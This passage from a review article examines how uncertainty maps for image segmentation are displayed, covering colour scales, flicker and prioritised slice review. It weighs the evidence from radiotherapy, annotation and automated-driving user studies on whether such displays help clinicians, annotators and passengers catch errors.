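Ye and colleagues also interviewed five people with a background in medical imaging, four of them with medical degrees. The participants compared a single mask, a pair of contours and a continuous map from a dropout network. They generally preferred the pair when it was unclear whether a whole structure, such as a protrusion, belonged to the nodule. The single mask was enough when little was in doubt. Some found that the continuous map blurred the nodule's shape, and one doctor mistook its values for brightness in the original scan.

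This comparison favours the contours for reasons besides their form. The network behind them was trained on inner and outer labels, whereas the one behind the continuous map was trained on ordinary outlines, so the displays carried different information. Every image also contained a nodule near the centre, so the interviews could not show whether people would notice a nodule that the model had missed completely, the case where contours are weakest.

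A team can test for that weakness by checking where clinicians' later corrections fall. If many lie far from any predicted line, the display also needs an area map.

### One colour scale for every image, or one for each

A fixed scale uses the same colour for the same value in every image, whereas a scale stretched to each image gives the strongest colour to the most uncertain pixels in that image, however small their value. Suppose that in a second patient's slice the model has missed part of the tumour, and the standard deviation is 0.40 in the missed part and 0.10 along the outline.

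| Part of the slice | Standard deviation | Position on a fixed scale, 0 to 0.5 | Position on a stretched scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slice, outline | 0.04 | 8% | 50% |
| Harmless slice, tonsil | 0.08 | 16% | 100% |
| Faulty slice, outline | 0.10 | 20% | 25% |
| Faulty slice, missed tumour | 0.40 | 80% | 100% |

A fixed blue-to-red scale leaves the whole harmless slice blue. Stretching the scale turns the healthy tonsil as red as the missed tumour and puts a green ring around a correct outline. That outline then looks twice as uncertain as the faulty one, although its uncertainty value is less than half as large.

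Stretching helps because many maps are so faint that a fixed scale shows almost nothing. In *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026) keep only the most uncertain 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent of each scan's voxels and rescale their uncertainty values to run from 0 to 1. The reviewer can start with the smallest share and add more if time allows. With their preferred combination of methods, the most uncertain 0.5 per cent of voxels included 76 per cent of those the model had wrongly left out, and the most uncertain 1 per cent included 92 per cent.

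A display of this kind marks voxels even when the segmentation is flawless. The scans in that study averaged about 62 million voxels, of which some 310,000 would still be coloured, with the most uncertain at the top of the scale. In one example from a deep ensemble, fewer than 1 per cent of voxels had any uncertainty, so marking the top 2 per cent would have meant a cutoff of zero. Brioso and colleagues mention a fixed cutoff, chosen on validation scans, as the alternative.

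Rogowski and colleagues kept the colours fixed in their hospital's planning software by adding a small block with the value 0.5 to the bottom of every image slice, so that each slice had the same maximum. A developer could instead use validation scans to choose a fixed range narrower than the full theoretical one, such as 0 to 0.2 for all patients. That would put the tonsil at 40 per cent of the scale and the missed tumour at the top. Differences above 0.2 would not be visible, but a clinician would probably check anything that uncertain regardless.

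If every patient's map has some red in it, the software is probably stretching the colour scale to fit each map. If known failures look as blue as good segmentations, the fixed range may be too wide. A numbered colour bar helps only people who read it, and one of the doctors Ye and colleagues interviewed said that checking the scale would slow the work down.

### Rainbow colours

*Probability maps for deep learning based head and neck tumor segmentation* (De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports the user test of the Groningen interface. The nine experts preferred a rainbow colour map and found it intuitive. They also liked a slider that sets a probability and draws the matching contour, for instance around everything at least 90 per cent likely to be tumour. These preferences need not conflict with the wish for two-way marks in the study by Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, because the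 slider also produces a single line that the clinician can edit. The user, rather than the hospital, chooses the cutoff.

In *The end of the rainbow*, an open letter to climate scientists, Hawkins, McNeall and colleagues object that the rainbow colour scale creates false boundaries between values and is often illegible to colour-blind readers. The University of Oslo's *Using better colours in science* attributes these problems to colours that change at an uneven rate and have no intuitive order. On the stretched map of the harmless slice, a smooth fall in uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.03 would run from yellow through green to light blue, and a clinician could mistake the boundaries between those colours for the edges of something in the tissue.

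Evidence also comes from diagnosis. In *Evaluation of artery visualizations* (2011), heart specialists looking for regions of low stress in artery walls made fewer mistakes with a colour map suited to human vision than with a rainbow. Harvard Gazette's *A better view of heart disease* (2011) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose from 39 to 91 per cent with the new tool, HemoVis. Colour alone can't explain that rise, because HemoVis also replaced a three-dimensional picture of the arteries with a flat diagram. Other experiments have had mixed results, and the rainbow does better at some tasks than at others.

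A rainbow scale may suit the Groningen task. Ziegfeld chose a wide range of colours so that users could tell the contours for different probabilities apart, and strong differences between neighbouring colours help with that. On a continuous map, the same differences create false boundaries. The test can't show whether the scale suits the task, since Ziegfeld collected only opinions, from volunteers who may have been keener on AI tools than their colleagues. Popularity is weak evidence in any case, because climate scientists keep choosing rainbow scales despite the research on their faults. This mismatch led Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues to test 39 climate scientists in *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists' Objective and Subjective Performance*.

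Systems also disagree about what red means. The Groningen interface colours tumour probability, with red for near-certain tumour. *Renal tumor segmentation, visualization, and segmentation confidence using ensembles of neural networks* runs the other way, from red for no chance of a kidney tumour to green for certainty. Rogowski and colleagues use red for strong disagreement between networks. The harmless slice would look like this in the three schemes:

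| Scheme | Centre of the tumour | Tonsil |
|---|---|---|
| Groningen interface | Red | Blue |
| Kidney tumour display | Green | Red |
| Rogowski and colleagues | Blue | Blue |

A clinician who moved from the Groningen interface to the kidney display without reading the legend could take the healthy tonsil for the tumour.

### Always visible or on request

Nobody can forget to open a map that is always visible. But it draws attention to the coloured regions before the clinician has formed a view of the scan. One oncologist in the study by Rogowski et al. worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region. And if harmless tonsils are coloured in patient after patient, clinicians may learn to ignore the colour.

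Showing the map only on request avoids both problems, but the user has to suspect something to ask for it. A clinician who finds the contour plausible has little reason to open the map, which is when it would be most useful. A reasonable compromise is to show the light for the whole structure at all times and the voxel detail on request, if the light's cutoff is sound. At a cutoff of 0.10, the harmless slice gets a green light and the faulty one a red light. But a fault with a standard deviation of 0.08 would also get a green light, and the clinician might never open the map.

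Participants in the study by Huet-Dastarac and colleagues thought voxel detail was more useful at the planning stage, and the light for the whole structure more useful when staff adapt a plan during treatment. But their scores for the two situations did not differ significantly.

Controls can also confuse operators. On some slices the Groningen model gave no voxel a tumour probability of 90 per cent, so setting the slider there left the scan blank. The prototype displayed a warning, and testers asked for it to include instructions on what to do next. An uncertainty display should likewise explain a blank scan, which could mean that the model is confident, the cutoff is high or someone has switched the map off.

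Once a clinician has moved part of a contour, its red colour refers to a line that is no longer there. One suggestion from the Groningen tests was to draw the model's contour and the clinician's changes in different styles, for example dashed and solid. Another was to block saving until the user had accepted every slice. That would guard against skipped slices even when the map is off, though it can't ensure that anyone looked carefully.

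### Still images and video

Kunze and colleagues tested which marks people read as urgent. They used one overlay on the lane to show uncertainty about steering and another, made of bars across the road ahead, to show uncertainty about braking and accelerating. Neither overlay showed uncertainty per pixel. Each of the 46 participants saw one overlay in 11 versions, each varying a single property, such as size, hue, transparency or flashing rate. They sorted three levels of each version by urgency, then rated from 0 to 100 how well the version suited the purpose.

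A sorting score of 1 means that everyone chose the same order, and 0.5 means that there was no common order.

| Property | Sorting score, steering / braking | Preference, steering / braking |
|---|---|---|
| Hue (blue, purple, red) | 0.96 / 0.99 | 83 / 79 |
| Transparency | 0.91 / 0.87 | 68 / 59 |
| Flashing rate | 0.90 / 0.90 | 66 / 59 |
| Saturation | 0.96 / 0.93 | 65 / 58 |

Hue had the highest preference ratings for both overlays and the highest sorting score for braking. For steering, hue and saturation had the same sorting score. Results for blur were less consistent, but participants tended to rank sharper marks as more urgent, even though map readers take a blurred symbol to mean uncertainty. Blurring the lane overlay to show uncertainty about steering might therefore make the warning look less important.

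The researchers asked about urgency because people in a pilot study had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. The results therefore show which marks look urgent, but not whether drivers understand what the car is unsure about. Participants also saw the three levels side by side on a monitor, whereas a driver would see one level at a time, in changing light. Effects on drivers' trust and reactions need separate tests.

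The result for flashing matters for any display on live video, because uncertainty maps can flash by accident. Suppose the example came from a camera running at ten frames per second, and the value at one spot alternated between 0.04 and 0.06 with each frame. With a cutoff of 0.05, the mark there would flash five times a second although nothing in the scene had changed. Monte Carlo dropout makes this more likely, because its random passes give slightly different values even on identical frames. An operator would probably read the flashing as a sign of urgency.

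Stretching the colour scale to fit each frame causes a different kind of flicker. When the tonsil moves out of view, the outline becomes the most uncertain part of the picture, and its colour jumps from the middle of the scale to the top while its uncertainty stays at 0.04. The same jump can occur when a clinician scrolls through the slices of a scan.

Averaging over several frames steadies the picture but delays real warnings. Using separate cutoffs for showing and hiding the mark avoids most of that delay. If the mark appears above 0.07 and disappears below 0.03, a spot that alternates between values just above and below 0.05 stays unmarked, while an object that suddenly reaches 0.08 is marked in the first frame. However, an object that stays at 0.06 is never marked, whereas a single cutoff of 0.05 would mark it continuously.

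## Whether uncertainty maps help clinicians correct segmentations

Researchers have to watch clinicians correct automatic contours with and without an uncertainty map to find out whether it helps. Few have done so, and most of those work in radiotherapy, where the contours mark the region to irradiate (the target) and nearby organs. They recorded how long the editing took, how much of the contour the clinicians changed and how confident the clinicians felt.

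### Faster editing in the second round

Rogowski and colleagues asked four oncologists at Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden, to correct prostate and rectum contours for 35 patients. The oncologists had 7 to 18 years of contouring experience. The contours came from ten networks per organ, trained on 434 earlier patients from the same hospital. The uncertainty map showed the standard deviation of the networks' probabilities.

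Each oncologist first worked through all 35 patients in random order without the map. At least four weeks later, they started again from the same unedited contours, with the map but without access to their earlier answers.

| Oncologist | Median time per patient, first round | Change in second round, with map |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (estimated) | None (estimated) |
| C | 4.5 min | −0.7 min (15%) |
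| D | 7.0 min | −1.0 min (14%) |
| E | 6.0 min | −2.0 min (33%) |

The oncologists recorded their own times, which cover loading and editing both organs. Oncologist B estimated seven minutes for both rounds, so the time saving is based on three people.

All four oncologists changed fewer voxels of the prostate contour in the second round. The drop was largest where the networks agreed most, reaching 50 per cent where the standard deviation was below 0.1 out of a maximum of 0.5. The researchers were surprised, because they had expected the oncologists to concentrate on the most uncertain regions. The researchers concluded that the oncologists had come to trust the contour more where the map showed low uncertainty. Edits to the rectum showed no clear trend.

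Fewer edits are an improvement only if the skipped edits were unnecessary. The study can't show whether they were, because it compared the edited contours with the networks' contour and not with an independent reference. For one patient, oncologist B's prostate contour had a Dice score of 0.91 with the networks' contour in the first round and 0.98 in the second. B may have made needless changes the first time or overlooked necessary ones the second time. For another patient, oncologist E left a highly uncertain region out of the rectum contour in the first round and included it in the second. The map probably prompted that edit, but nobody checked whether the edit was correct.

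The contours also needed little correction. In the first round, the median Dice between edited and unedited contours was 0.97 to 0.99. A map could save time on contours like these by discouraging cosmetic changes, but that would be little evidence of how well it helps clinicians correct a serious fault.

The confidence ratings fit poorly with the idea of growing trust. The study compared the two rounds on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and lower values mean more confidence without the map. The group scored 0.44 for the prostate, a small but statistically significant drop in confidence, and 0.47 for the rectum, which was not significant. So the oncologists edited less of the prostate while feeling slightly less sure of the result. Oncologist D lost confidence in both organs and was the only one who did not find the map helpful, yet worked 14 per cent faster in the second round. Oncologist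 E gained a little confidence in both. The researchers consider the group's change too small to matter clinically.

### The same question with the order balanced

*Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the map from the effect of repeating the task. Six clinicians edited contours for ten patients with rectal cancer, in two rounds two months apart. In each round, every clinician edited five contours with a map and five without, in random order. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Lund study.

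For an earlier study, five observers had each contoured the mesorectum, the tissue around the rectum, in all ten patients. The researchers picked one of the five contours at random to serve as the automatic contour and made the uncertainty map from the observers' disagreement. They told the clinicians that a deep-learning model had produced both.

This design ensured that the map was bright where people really do draw the line differently. But the map showed only disagreement between people, which Kahl and colleagues would class as aleatoric uncertainty. People had also drawn the contours, which are therefore unlikely to have contained the kinds of mistake that networks make, such as labelling a healthy tonsil as a tumour.

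The study's main figures are in its abstract, published in the congress book of the European radiotherapy society, ESTRO (2026). The researchers took the times from screen recordings.

| Condition | Median editing time per patient |
|---|---|
| Without map, both rounds | 4.1 min |
| With map, both rounds | 4.2 min |
| First round, with and without map | 6.2 min |
| Second round, with and without map | 3.4 min |

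The uncertainty map made almost no difference to correction time, but repetition cut it by 45 per cent. The amount of editing was also similar with and without the map, and fell from 3.0 to 1.1 cm³ between the rounds.

In questionnaires and interviews, the clinicians' answers suggested that workload, mood, memory and the contour already on the screen influenced them more than the map did. They had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. They thought maps might help with poor contours if clinicians learned to trust them. Maruccio and colleagues likewise conclude that maps may have limited value when the contour is already good.

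### How much of the saving repetition could explain

In the Lund study, the oncologist had already edited every contour before editing it with the map, so the study measured only the combined effect of the map and repetition on editing time. In the rectal study, which measured the two effects separately, the map increased editing time by about 0.1 minutes and repetition reduced it by about 2.8 minutes.

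Oncologist D's median time fell from 7.0 to 6.0 minutes. The map's effect is unclear because nobody measured how much faster D would have been in a second round without it.

| Assumed saving from repetition alone | D's expected time in round two without the map | Implied effect of the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 min | 1.0 min faster |
| 14% | 6.0 min | None |
| 45%, as in the rectal study | 3.8 min | 2.2 min slower |

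A repetition effect a third as large as the one in the rectal study would account for all the time C and D saved. For E, the effect would need to be about three quarters as large. The last row of the table shows that the Lund figures are compatible even with a map that slows people down, though the row is not a prediction.

The halving of edits in low-uncertainty regions could be an effect of the map, which marks those regions as safe, but repetition could also explain it. Oncologists who see the same patients again may stop making small optional changes, and if most of those changes were in low-uncertainty regions, edits there would fall even if the map had no effect. The rectum contours don't help separate the two explanations, because the oncologists also saw those with a map in the second round.

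Clinicians can also edit less over time without an uncertainty map, even when the patients are new. *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring* (Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues) followed four radiographers at a clinic in Cyprus who corrected automatic organ contours for more than 400 patients. For 13 of 14 structures, the final contours were closer to the automatic ones in routine use than they had been when the clinic first evaluated the software. Within ten days of the researchers showing the staff these findings, one radiographer's average surface Dice, which measures how closely two outlines match, fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The amount of editing evidently depends on habit and on whether people know that someone is checking, so a study that compares two rounds of editing a month apart needs a control group to attribute any change to a map.

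The rectal study doesn't prove that repetition caused the saving in Lund, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

- **The map.** The Lund oncologists saw the disagreement of real networks, whereas the rectal maps imitated a network. If clinicians sensed that the rectal maps had little to do with the contour in front of them, they had good reason to ignore them.
- **The organ.** Clinicians may find a map more useful for a prostate than for the mesorectum, or the reverse.
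- **The amount of practice.** By the end of the first round, the Lund oncologists had edited 35 patients, so they may have had less left to learn than clinicians who had edited ten. They would also have found it harder to remember individual patients. On the other hand, they could start again after four weeks instead of two months, which left less time to forget.
- **The sample.** The rectal study included 60 edits with the map and 60 without, and the times varied widely, by ±3.3 minutes. Treating that figure as a standard deviation and the edits as independent gives a margin of error of roughly 1.2 minutes either way. A real saving as large as C's or D's could therefore have gone unnoticed.

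Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order may have biased their results and that they did not measure how much an oncologist's contours vary from one occasion to the next. Having two of the four oncologists start with the map would have largely separated m from r. The only experiment so far that balanced the order found no time saving, but it was too small to exclude a modest one.

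### Reviewing slices in order of priority

Software can use uncertainty to decide which slices a clinician looks at first, instead of colouring the scan. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, tried this with a radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist at a Dutch proton therapy centre. The two clinicians reviewed automatic contours of head and neck organs in sessions limited to five minutes, to force them to set priorities. They marked the slices they would edit but did not edit them.

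In the first session they chose their own route through the scan. Both moved from slice to slice in anatomical order, often going back to check a neighbouring slice. In the second session the software sorted the slices of each organ by a score:

score(s) = w₁·uncertainty(s) + w₂·dose(s) + w₃·error(s)

Each clinician set the weights, which add up to one. The error term was the true difference between the network's contour and the one used for the patient's treatment, so it gave the clinicians near-perfect information about the errors. The researchers told them only that an automatic method had computed it, so that they would not rely on it too heavily. The oncologist gave it a weight of only 0.10 and the technologist a weight of zero. Both relied much more on the radiation dose, which they knew from daily work, and gave it weights of 0.65 and 0.50.

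Both the oncologist and the technologist found the sorted order tiring and confusing. The oncologist objected that "jumping between slices is not logical", because it breaks up the three-dimensional picture a clinician builds while scrolling. For one salivary gland, the oncologist went through the list from lowest priority to highest. The technologist kept returning to anatomical order. The researchers scored each route from 0 (the suggested order) to 1 (the worst possible order). On the brainstem, the technologist scored 0.92 and the oncologist 0.95, whereas a random order would have scored 0.42.

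Two participants are too few to show how common these problems are, and the technologist saw the same patient in both sessions by mistake. But the complaint has a plausible cause, and it affects how much time such a system could save. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues simulated the review of 42 patients to estimate that saving.

In the simulation, a clinician takes an average of 4.2 seconds to look at a slice, a figure from an earlier study, plus one second for every ten wrong pixels they correct. An unaided clinician looks at every slice of six organs. With perfect error guidance, the software shows exactly the slices that contain errors, not counting small errors near the outline that resemble the differences between two clinicians' contours. With dose guidance, it shows only slices where the dose exceeds a limit for the organ. The researchers ran each guided version twice, once at the normal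 speed and once with four extra seconds per slice for the clinician to get oriented.

| Review | Slices viewed | Share of errors reached | Total time | Total time with 4 s extra per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 140 | 100% | 1,036 s | – |
| Perfect error guidance | 98 | 100% | 855 s | 1,233 s |
| Dose guidance | 96 | 68% | 659 s | 1,031 s |

Perfect error guidance saves 181 seconds, or 17 per cent, almost all of it by skipping 42 slices that need no correction. The saving is limited because the clinician still has to correct every error. It disappears if each suggested slice takes about 1.9 seconds longer than usual, and with four extra seconds per slice, the guided review takes 19 per cent longer than the unaided one. The researchers did not measure how much extra time disoriented clinicians need, so nobody knows whether it would be more or less than 1.9 seconds per slice in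 a working system.

A real uncertainty map, with its false alarms and missed errors, would also do worse than perfect guidance. Dose guidance was the fastest method, but it skipped about a third of the errors. For the brainstem, it cut the time from 182 to 48 seconds and reached only 20 per cent of the errors. Skipping errors may be acceptable if they lie where the dose is too low to do harm, but the simulation did not calculate their effect on the patient.

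Having experts correct selected images has worked better in heart scans. *Temporal Uncertainty Localization to Enable Human-in-the-loop Analysis of Dynamic Contrast-enhanced Cardiac MRI* (2023) used uncertainty to pick a tenth of the frames in each scan for an expert to correct, and compared this with picking a tenth at random. Of the frames picked by uncertainty, 46.8 per cent had a failed segmentation, against 17.5 per cent of the random ones. Correcting the uncertain frames lowered the share of failures in the whole dataset from 16.2 to 11.3 per cent and raised the average Dice from 0.767 to 0.781. Correcting random frames left both almost unchanged.

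This is the most direct evidence that uncertainty can help experts use their time better. However, it concerns the choice of frames, not whether a map helps the expert find the fault within a frame. The frames also show the same part of the heart at different moments, so jumping between them may be less disorienting than jumping between slices at different heights in the neck.

### Counting the errors that clinicians catch

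Neither Rogowski and colleagues nor Maruccio and colleagues measured how many errors the clinicians caught, because neither study established beforehand which contours were wrong. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues knew where the errors were, but their simulated clinician corrects every error on every slice it views. An ESTRO abstract on prostate contours in ten patients similarly simulates editing by replacing every voxel above an uncertainty threshold with the correct label. In both simulations, looking in the right place guarantees a perfect correction, but a test with real clinicians would have to establish whether that happens in practice.

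An early experiment, from 2018, also did not check whether participants' outlines were correct. In *Evaluation of the uncertainty-awareness principle using a tumor detection scenario*, Maack, Hagen and Gillmann asked 12 people, from fields ranging from computer science to human biology, to outline a brain tumour on a single MRI slice. On average, participants rated their certainty about the tumour's border at 2.2 out of 5. They then saw the slice with lines around regions of similar uncertainty and rated their certainty about the tumour's location at 3.1. The study used no segmentation model, so the uncertainty came from measures of image noise. Maack and colleagues report the rise as a significant improvement but give no significance test for it, and participants always saw the new display second. People can also become more certain of a wrong border, so the higher ratings do not show that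 the display would improve their outlines.

Researchers can plant errors to measure how well reviewers detect them. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, hid faults in the material that staff check before an automated system plans a treatment. They told participants they were testing the software's ease of use and did not mention that it might contain errors. For cervical cancer, they deleted ten slices from a target contour in one test and one whole side of a contour in another. The first physicist found half of the errors. The researchers then discovered a software fault and started again with five plans, one of which had the missing slices. Every physicist who reviewed those plans missed the gap, although it was visible when scrolling through the scan and the software was designed to warn of large edits.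 The physicists' average confidence rating was 4 out of 5.

Studies of error detection need to count false alarms as well as errors found. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, had five physicists check 20 automated prostate plans. Some plans had the wrong dose, and some had the wrong safety margin around the target. Two physicists missed every margin error. The other three found them all but accepted only 13, 31 and 63 per cent of the correct margins. Neither adding the margin to the contour's name nor drawing a reference outline helped. These studies did not involve uncertainty maps, but their method would also work for comparing reviews with and without one.

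The planted errors would have to matter to the patient, but Kamath and colleagues (2024) found that radiation oncologists struggled to predict which changes to a contour would significantly alter the dose. Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, calculated the effect instead. They altered the contours of up to 17 organs in each of 30 patients with brain tumours, replanned the treatment with the altered contours, and classed an error as critical based on both its shape and its effect on the dose. By this standard, 180 of 507 contours were critical. Their checking software flagged 173 of these, along with 144 that were not critical. They did not test whether clinicians would have found the critical errors, with or without the flags.

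Maganti and Gowda also list the lack of a study with human readers among the limits of their evaluation. Such a study need not be very large. If clinicians caught 60 per cent of planted errors without a map and 80 per cent with one, researchers would need about 80 planted errors per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, or somewhat more to allow for differences between clinicians. Four oncologists who each edit contours for 35 patients, as in Lund, would review 140 cases per condition. These could include 80 faulty contours and 60 sound ones, on which the researchers could count unnecessary edits.

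## Whether displays help annotators, drivers and remote operators

In the strongest experiment on uncertainty displays, 120 people corrected image annotations and were randomly assigned to work with or without coloured cues. The experiment checked their corrections against an independent reference, which the studies of clinicians did not do. But the cues were colours on bounding boxes, the rectangles that an object detector draws around cars and people. Nobody saw a pixel map, so the results are only indirect evidence about segmentation.

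### Coloured boxes for annotators

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, recruited people online to correct a detector's boxes on street images from KITTI, a driving dataset. Half saw plain boxes. The other half saw boxes with borders ranging from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), and were told to pay most attention to the red boxes but check them all. Everyone corrected 15 images, which gave 1,800 trials, and could move or resize a box but not change its class. Participants needed no annotation experience but had to pass a practice test first.

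The detector predicted the aleatoric uncertainty of each of the four sides of a bounding box. The researchers calibrated these values and divided them by the size of the box, so that near and distant cars were comparable, then averaged the four values and showed the result as one colour. They also redrew the labels of all 97 images to get a reliable reference. Against that reference, the original KITTI labels had a mean IoU of 84.7 per cent, lower than the detector's 86.9.

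| | Plain boxes | Coloured boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU after correction | 88.28% | 88.98% |
| Time per image | 26.69 s | 24.76 s |
| Self-rated mental load (1 to 6) | 3.23 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 6) | 3.88 | 4.05 |

These gains are small. If a box should be 100 pixels wide and its only error is excess width, an IoU of 88.28 per cent corresponds to about 13.3 surplus pixels, and 88.98 per cent to about 12.4. Over 10,000 images, annotators would save about five hours out of 74. The differences in mental load and satisfaction were not statistically significant.

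The colour cues changed which boxes people edited. With plain boxes, annotators were less likely to edit a box when the detector was more uncertain about it, and they often adjusted boxes that already fitted well. With coloured boxes, they were more likely to edit the uncertain ones and left more of the blue boxes alone, much as the oncologists in Lund edited less where their map showed low uncertainty. Here the researchers could check the results against a reference, and average quality did not fall, so gains elsewhere must have offset any losses on blue boxes.

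The statistical support is weaker than the averages suggest. The main tests looked only for an improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. In a model that tested for a difference in either direction, the gain in quality remained significant but the saving in time did not (p = 0.086, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cues had no effect). The gain in quality also shrank when the researchers allowed for how good the detector's boxes had been to begin with:

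| Images | Gain in mean IoU, in points | p |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| All, allowing for the starting boxes | 0.40 | 0.136 |
| Medium and difficult | 0.87 | 0.008 |
| Medium and difficult, allowing for the starting boxes | 0.55 | 0.040 |

Allowing for the quality of the starting boxes lowered the estimate from 0.70 to 0.40. That should happen mainly if the two groups started from boxes of different quality. Each participant got a random draw of images, so the group with cues may have drawn slightly more favourable boxes. If so, 0.40 is the fairer figure for the whole set. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues attribute the drop to easy images, on which cues have little to add, but this doesn't really explain it because both analyses include the same easy images.

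The evidence that the cues help is stronger for harder images, meaning those on which the detector was more uncertain on average. On the easiest third, the cues made no significant difference to quality or time. The clearest gain in quality came on the middle third. On the hardest third, the cues saved about 2.8 seconds per image, but the gain in quality fell just short of significance. The benefit did not rise steadily with difficulty, contrary to what the paper's account of guided attention predicts.

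### What would have to hold for pixel maps

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues list segmentation masks among the cases they did not test. Several features of their experiment made the cue easy to use, and an ordinary pixel map has few of these features.

Each object had one colour, so an annotator could rank ten cars at a glance. A per-pixel uncertainty map tends to highlight the outlines of all ten. To allow the same ranking, the software would first have to reduce the map to one value per object, as Rottmann and Schubert did for predicted segments, and correct for object size, as the box study did.

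To help in the same way, a segmentation model's uncertainty would have to rank its errors about as well as the detector's did. The researchers trained the detector on KITTI, calibrated its uncertainty for each class, and then tested people on KITTI images. Annotators often work on images from a new city or camera, where calibration is usually worse.

A cue would save annotators a substantial share of their time only if repairs were quick, because it shortens only the search for faults. Dragging one side of a box takes a moment, but repainting the edge of a mask can take much longer. For example, if an annotator spent 10 seconds finding faults and 15 seconds repairing them, a cue that cut the search by a fifth would reduce the total time by 8 per cent. If repairs took 60 seconds, the same cue would save less than 3 per cent.

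People would also have to recognise the fault once they looked at it. This is easy when a rectangle cuts off a car's bumper, but a red edge on a blurred lung nodule may draw attention to a place where the annotator can do no better than the model.

A pixel map might have an advantage over coloured boxes because it could in principle show uncertainty on an object the detector missed, where there is no box to colour. Missing objects are common in this kind of data. When the researchers relabelled the 97 images, they added 430 objects that the original labels had left out, nearly all of them cars that were distant, half hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. However, the study scored quality only on objects that already had a box, and it offers no evidence on whether a pixel map would lead annotators to add the missing ones.

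### Showing passengers the segmentation itself

Research on passengers in automated vehicles has mostly displayed the labels rather than their uncertainty. Passengers see pedestrians in one colour and vehicles in another, and can judge from the gaps and mistakes how well the car perceives the street.

Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, tested segmentation displays in two online studies. In the first, 32 people watched a simulated ride with no display, with labels on a tablet, or with labels drawn over the view through the windscreen. The simulation coloured every object correctly, so this study provides no evidence about how people respond to segmentation errors. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is around them and what is likely to happen next, was rated higher with the overlay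 that included traffic signs than with no display (19.6 against 16.3).

The second study used footage of a real drive through Ulm, Germany, labelled by a network trained on Cityscapes. The researchers left in the flicker from labels changing between frames to show the network's uncertainty. The 41 participants watched the drive with and without the overlay. Their self-rated situation awareness was 21.0 with it and 16.6 without it. Trust was almost the same, at 3.32 and 3.31, and mental effort did not differ significantly.

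Participants also rated the car's ability to recognise objects more highly when they saw the overlay, even though the drive was the same and the overlay exposed the network's mistakes. At least one participant came away with a lower opinion, writing that the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works". The researchers did not compare these ratings with the network's actual accuracy, so it is unclear which reaction was more accurate.

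Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, followed 50 people over three days. Each morning and evening they watched an eight-minute commute with coloured labels and with icons predicting whether pedestrians would cross. Average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Situation awareness and mental workload did not change.

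No group watched the rides without the display, so the rise in trust can't be credited to it. All six rides were smooth and uneventful, which might have raised trust on its own. Half of the participants left written comments, which suggest that the display sometimes undermined trust. Ten people complained of incorrect labels or icons, such as a statue marked as a person and people missed at a bus stop. Nine objected to clutter and flashing, and one of them reported headaches.

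Neither display showed an uncertainty value for any pixel, although both papers describe their displays as conveying uncertainty. A car that the network labels "vehicle" with a probability of 0.51 gets the same blue as one labelled with 0.99. The passenger can't tell that the first label is much less certain unless it changes between frames. Jansen and colleagues also coloured pedestrians and cyclists the same red, so a cyclist mislabelled as a pedestrian would look correct.

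A label display can reveal some confident mistakes that an uncertainty map misses, though. If the network is 99 per cent sure that a pedestrian is part of the road, the uncertainty map is blank there, but the label display leaves the pedestrian uncoloured while everyone else on the crossing is red. A passenger who has already seen the pedestrian can notice the mistake. The label display therefore helps people judge the car more than it helps them find hazards they have overlooked.

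Neither study measured whether passengers noticed more failures. On the situation awareness questionnaire, people rate how well they understood the scene, and their ratings may be wrong. Rising trust is hard to interpret for the same reason. The network in Jansen and colleagues' study made the same kinds of mistake on the third day as on the first. People who trusted it more by then may have been too sceptical at the start, or they may have stopped checking. Researchers could test these explanations by listing the failures in each video, asking participants to press a key whenever they saw one, and counting false alarms as well as correct detections.

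### Symbols and confidence values for drivers

A driver who may have to take over needs to know that something is wrong, but may not need to know where. Experiments on simpler displays have measured how drivers respond, with conflicting results on trust.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, put drivers in a simulator with other tasks to do while the car drove itself. One group saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, that group had more time left before a collision. Its drivers were also more aware that the system could fail, and trusted it more. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013), a row of bars showed how well the automation was working. According to Colley and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars took over faster but trusted the automation less.

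Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022), in *Can you rely on me?*, tested 49 participants in a simulator where the car was unsure what a pedestrian would do. Participants could enter their own decision to stop or drive on. They took longer to respond when the car announced its intended decision with a confidence value, and longest when that value was low. They also gave lower trust and usability ratings than with a display that had no confidence value.

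| Experiment | Display | Response | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues | Symbol for uncertainty | More time before a collision | Higher |
| Helldin and colleagues | Row of bars | Faster takeover | Lower |
| Peintner and colleagues | Planned decision with a confidence value | Slower decision | Lower |

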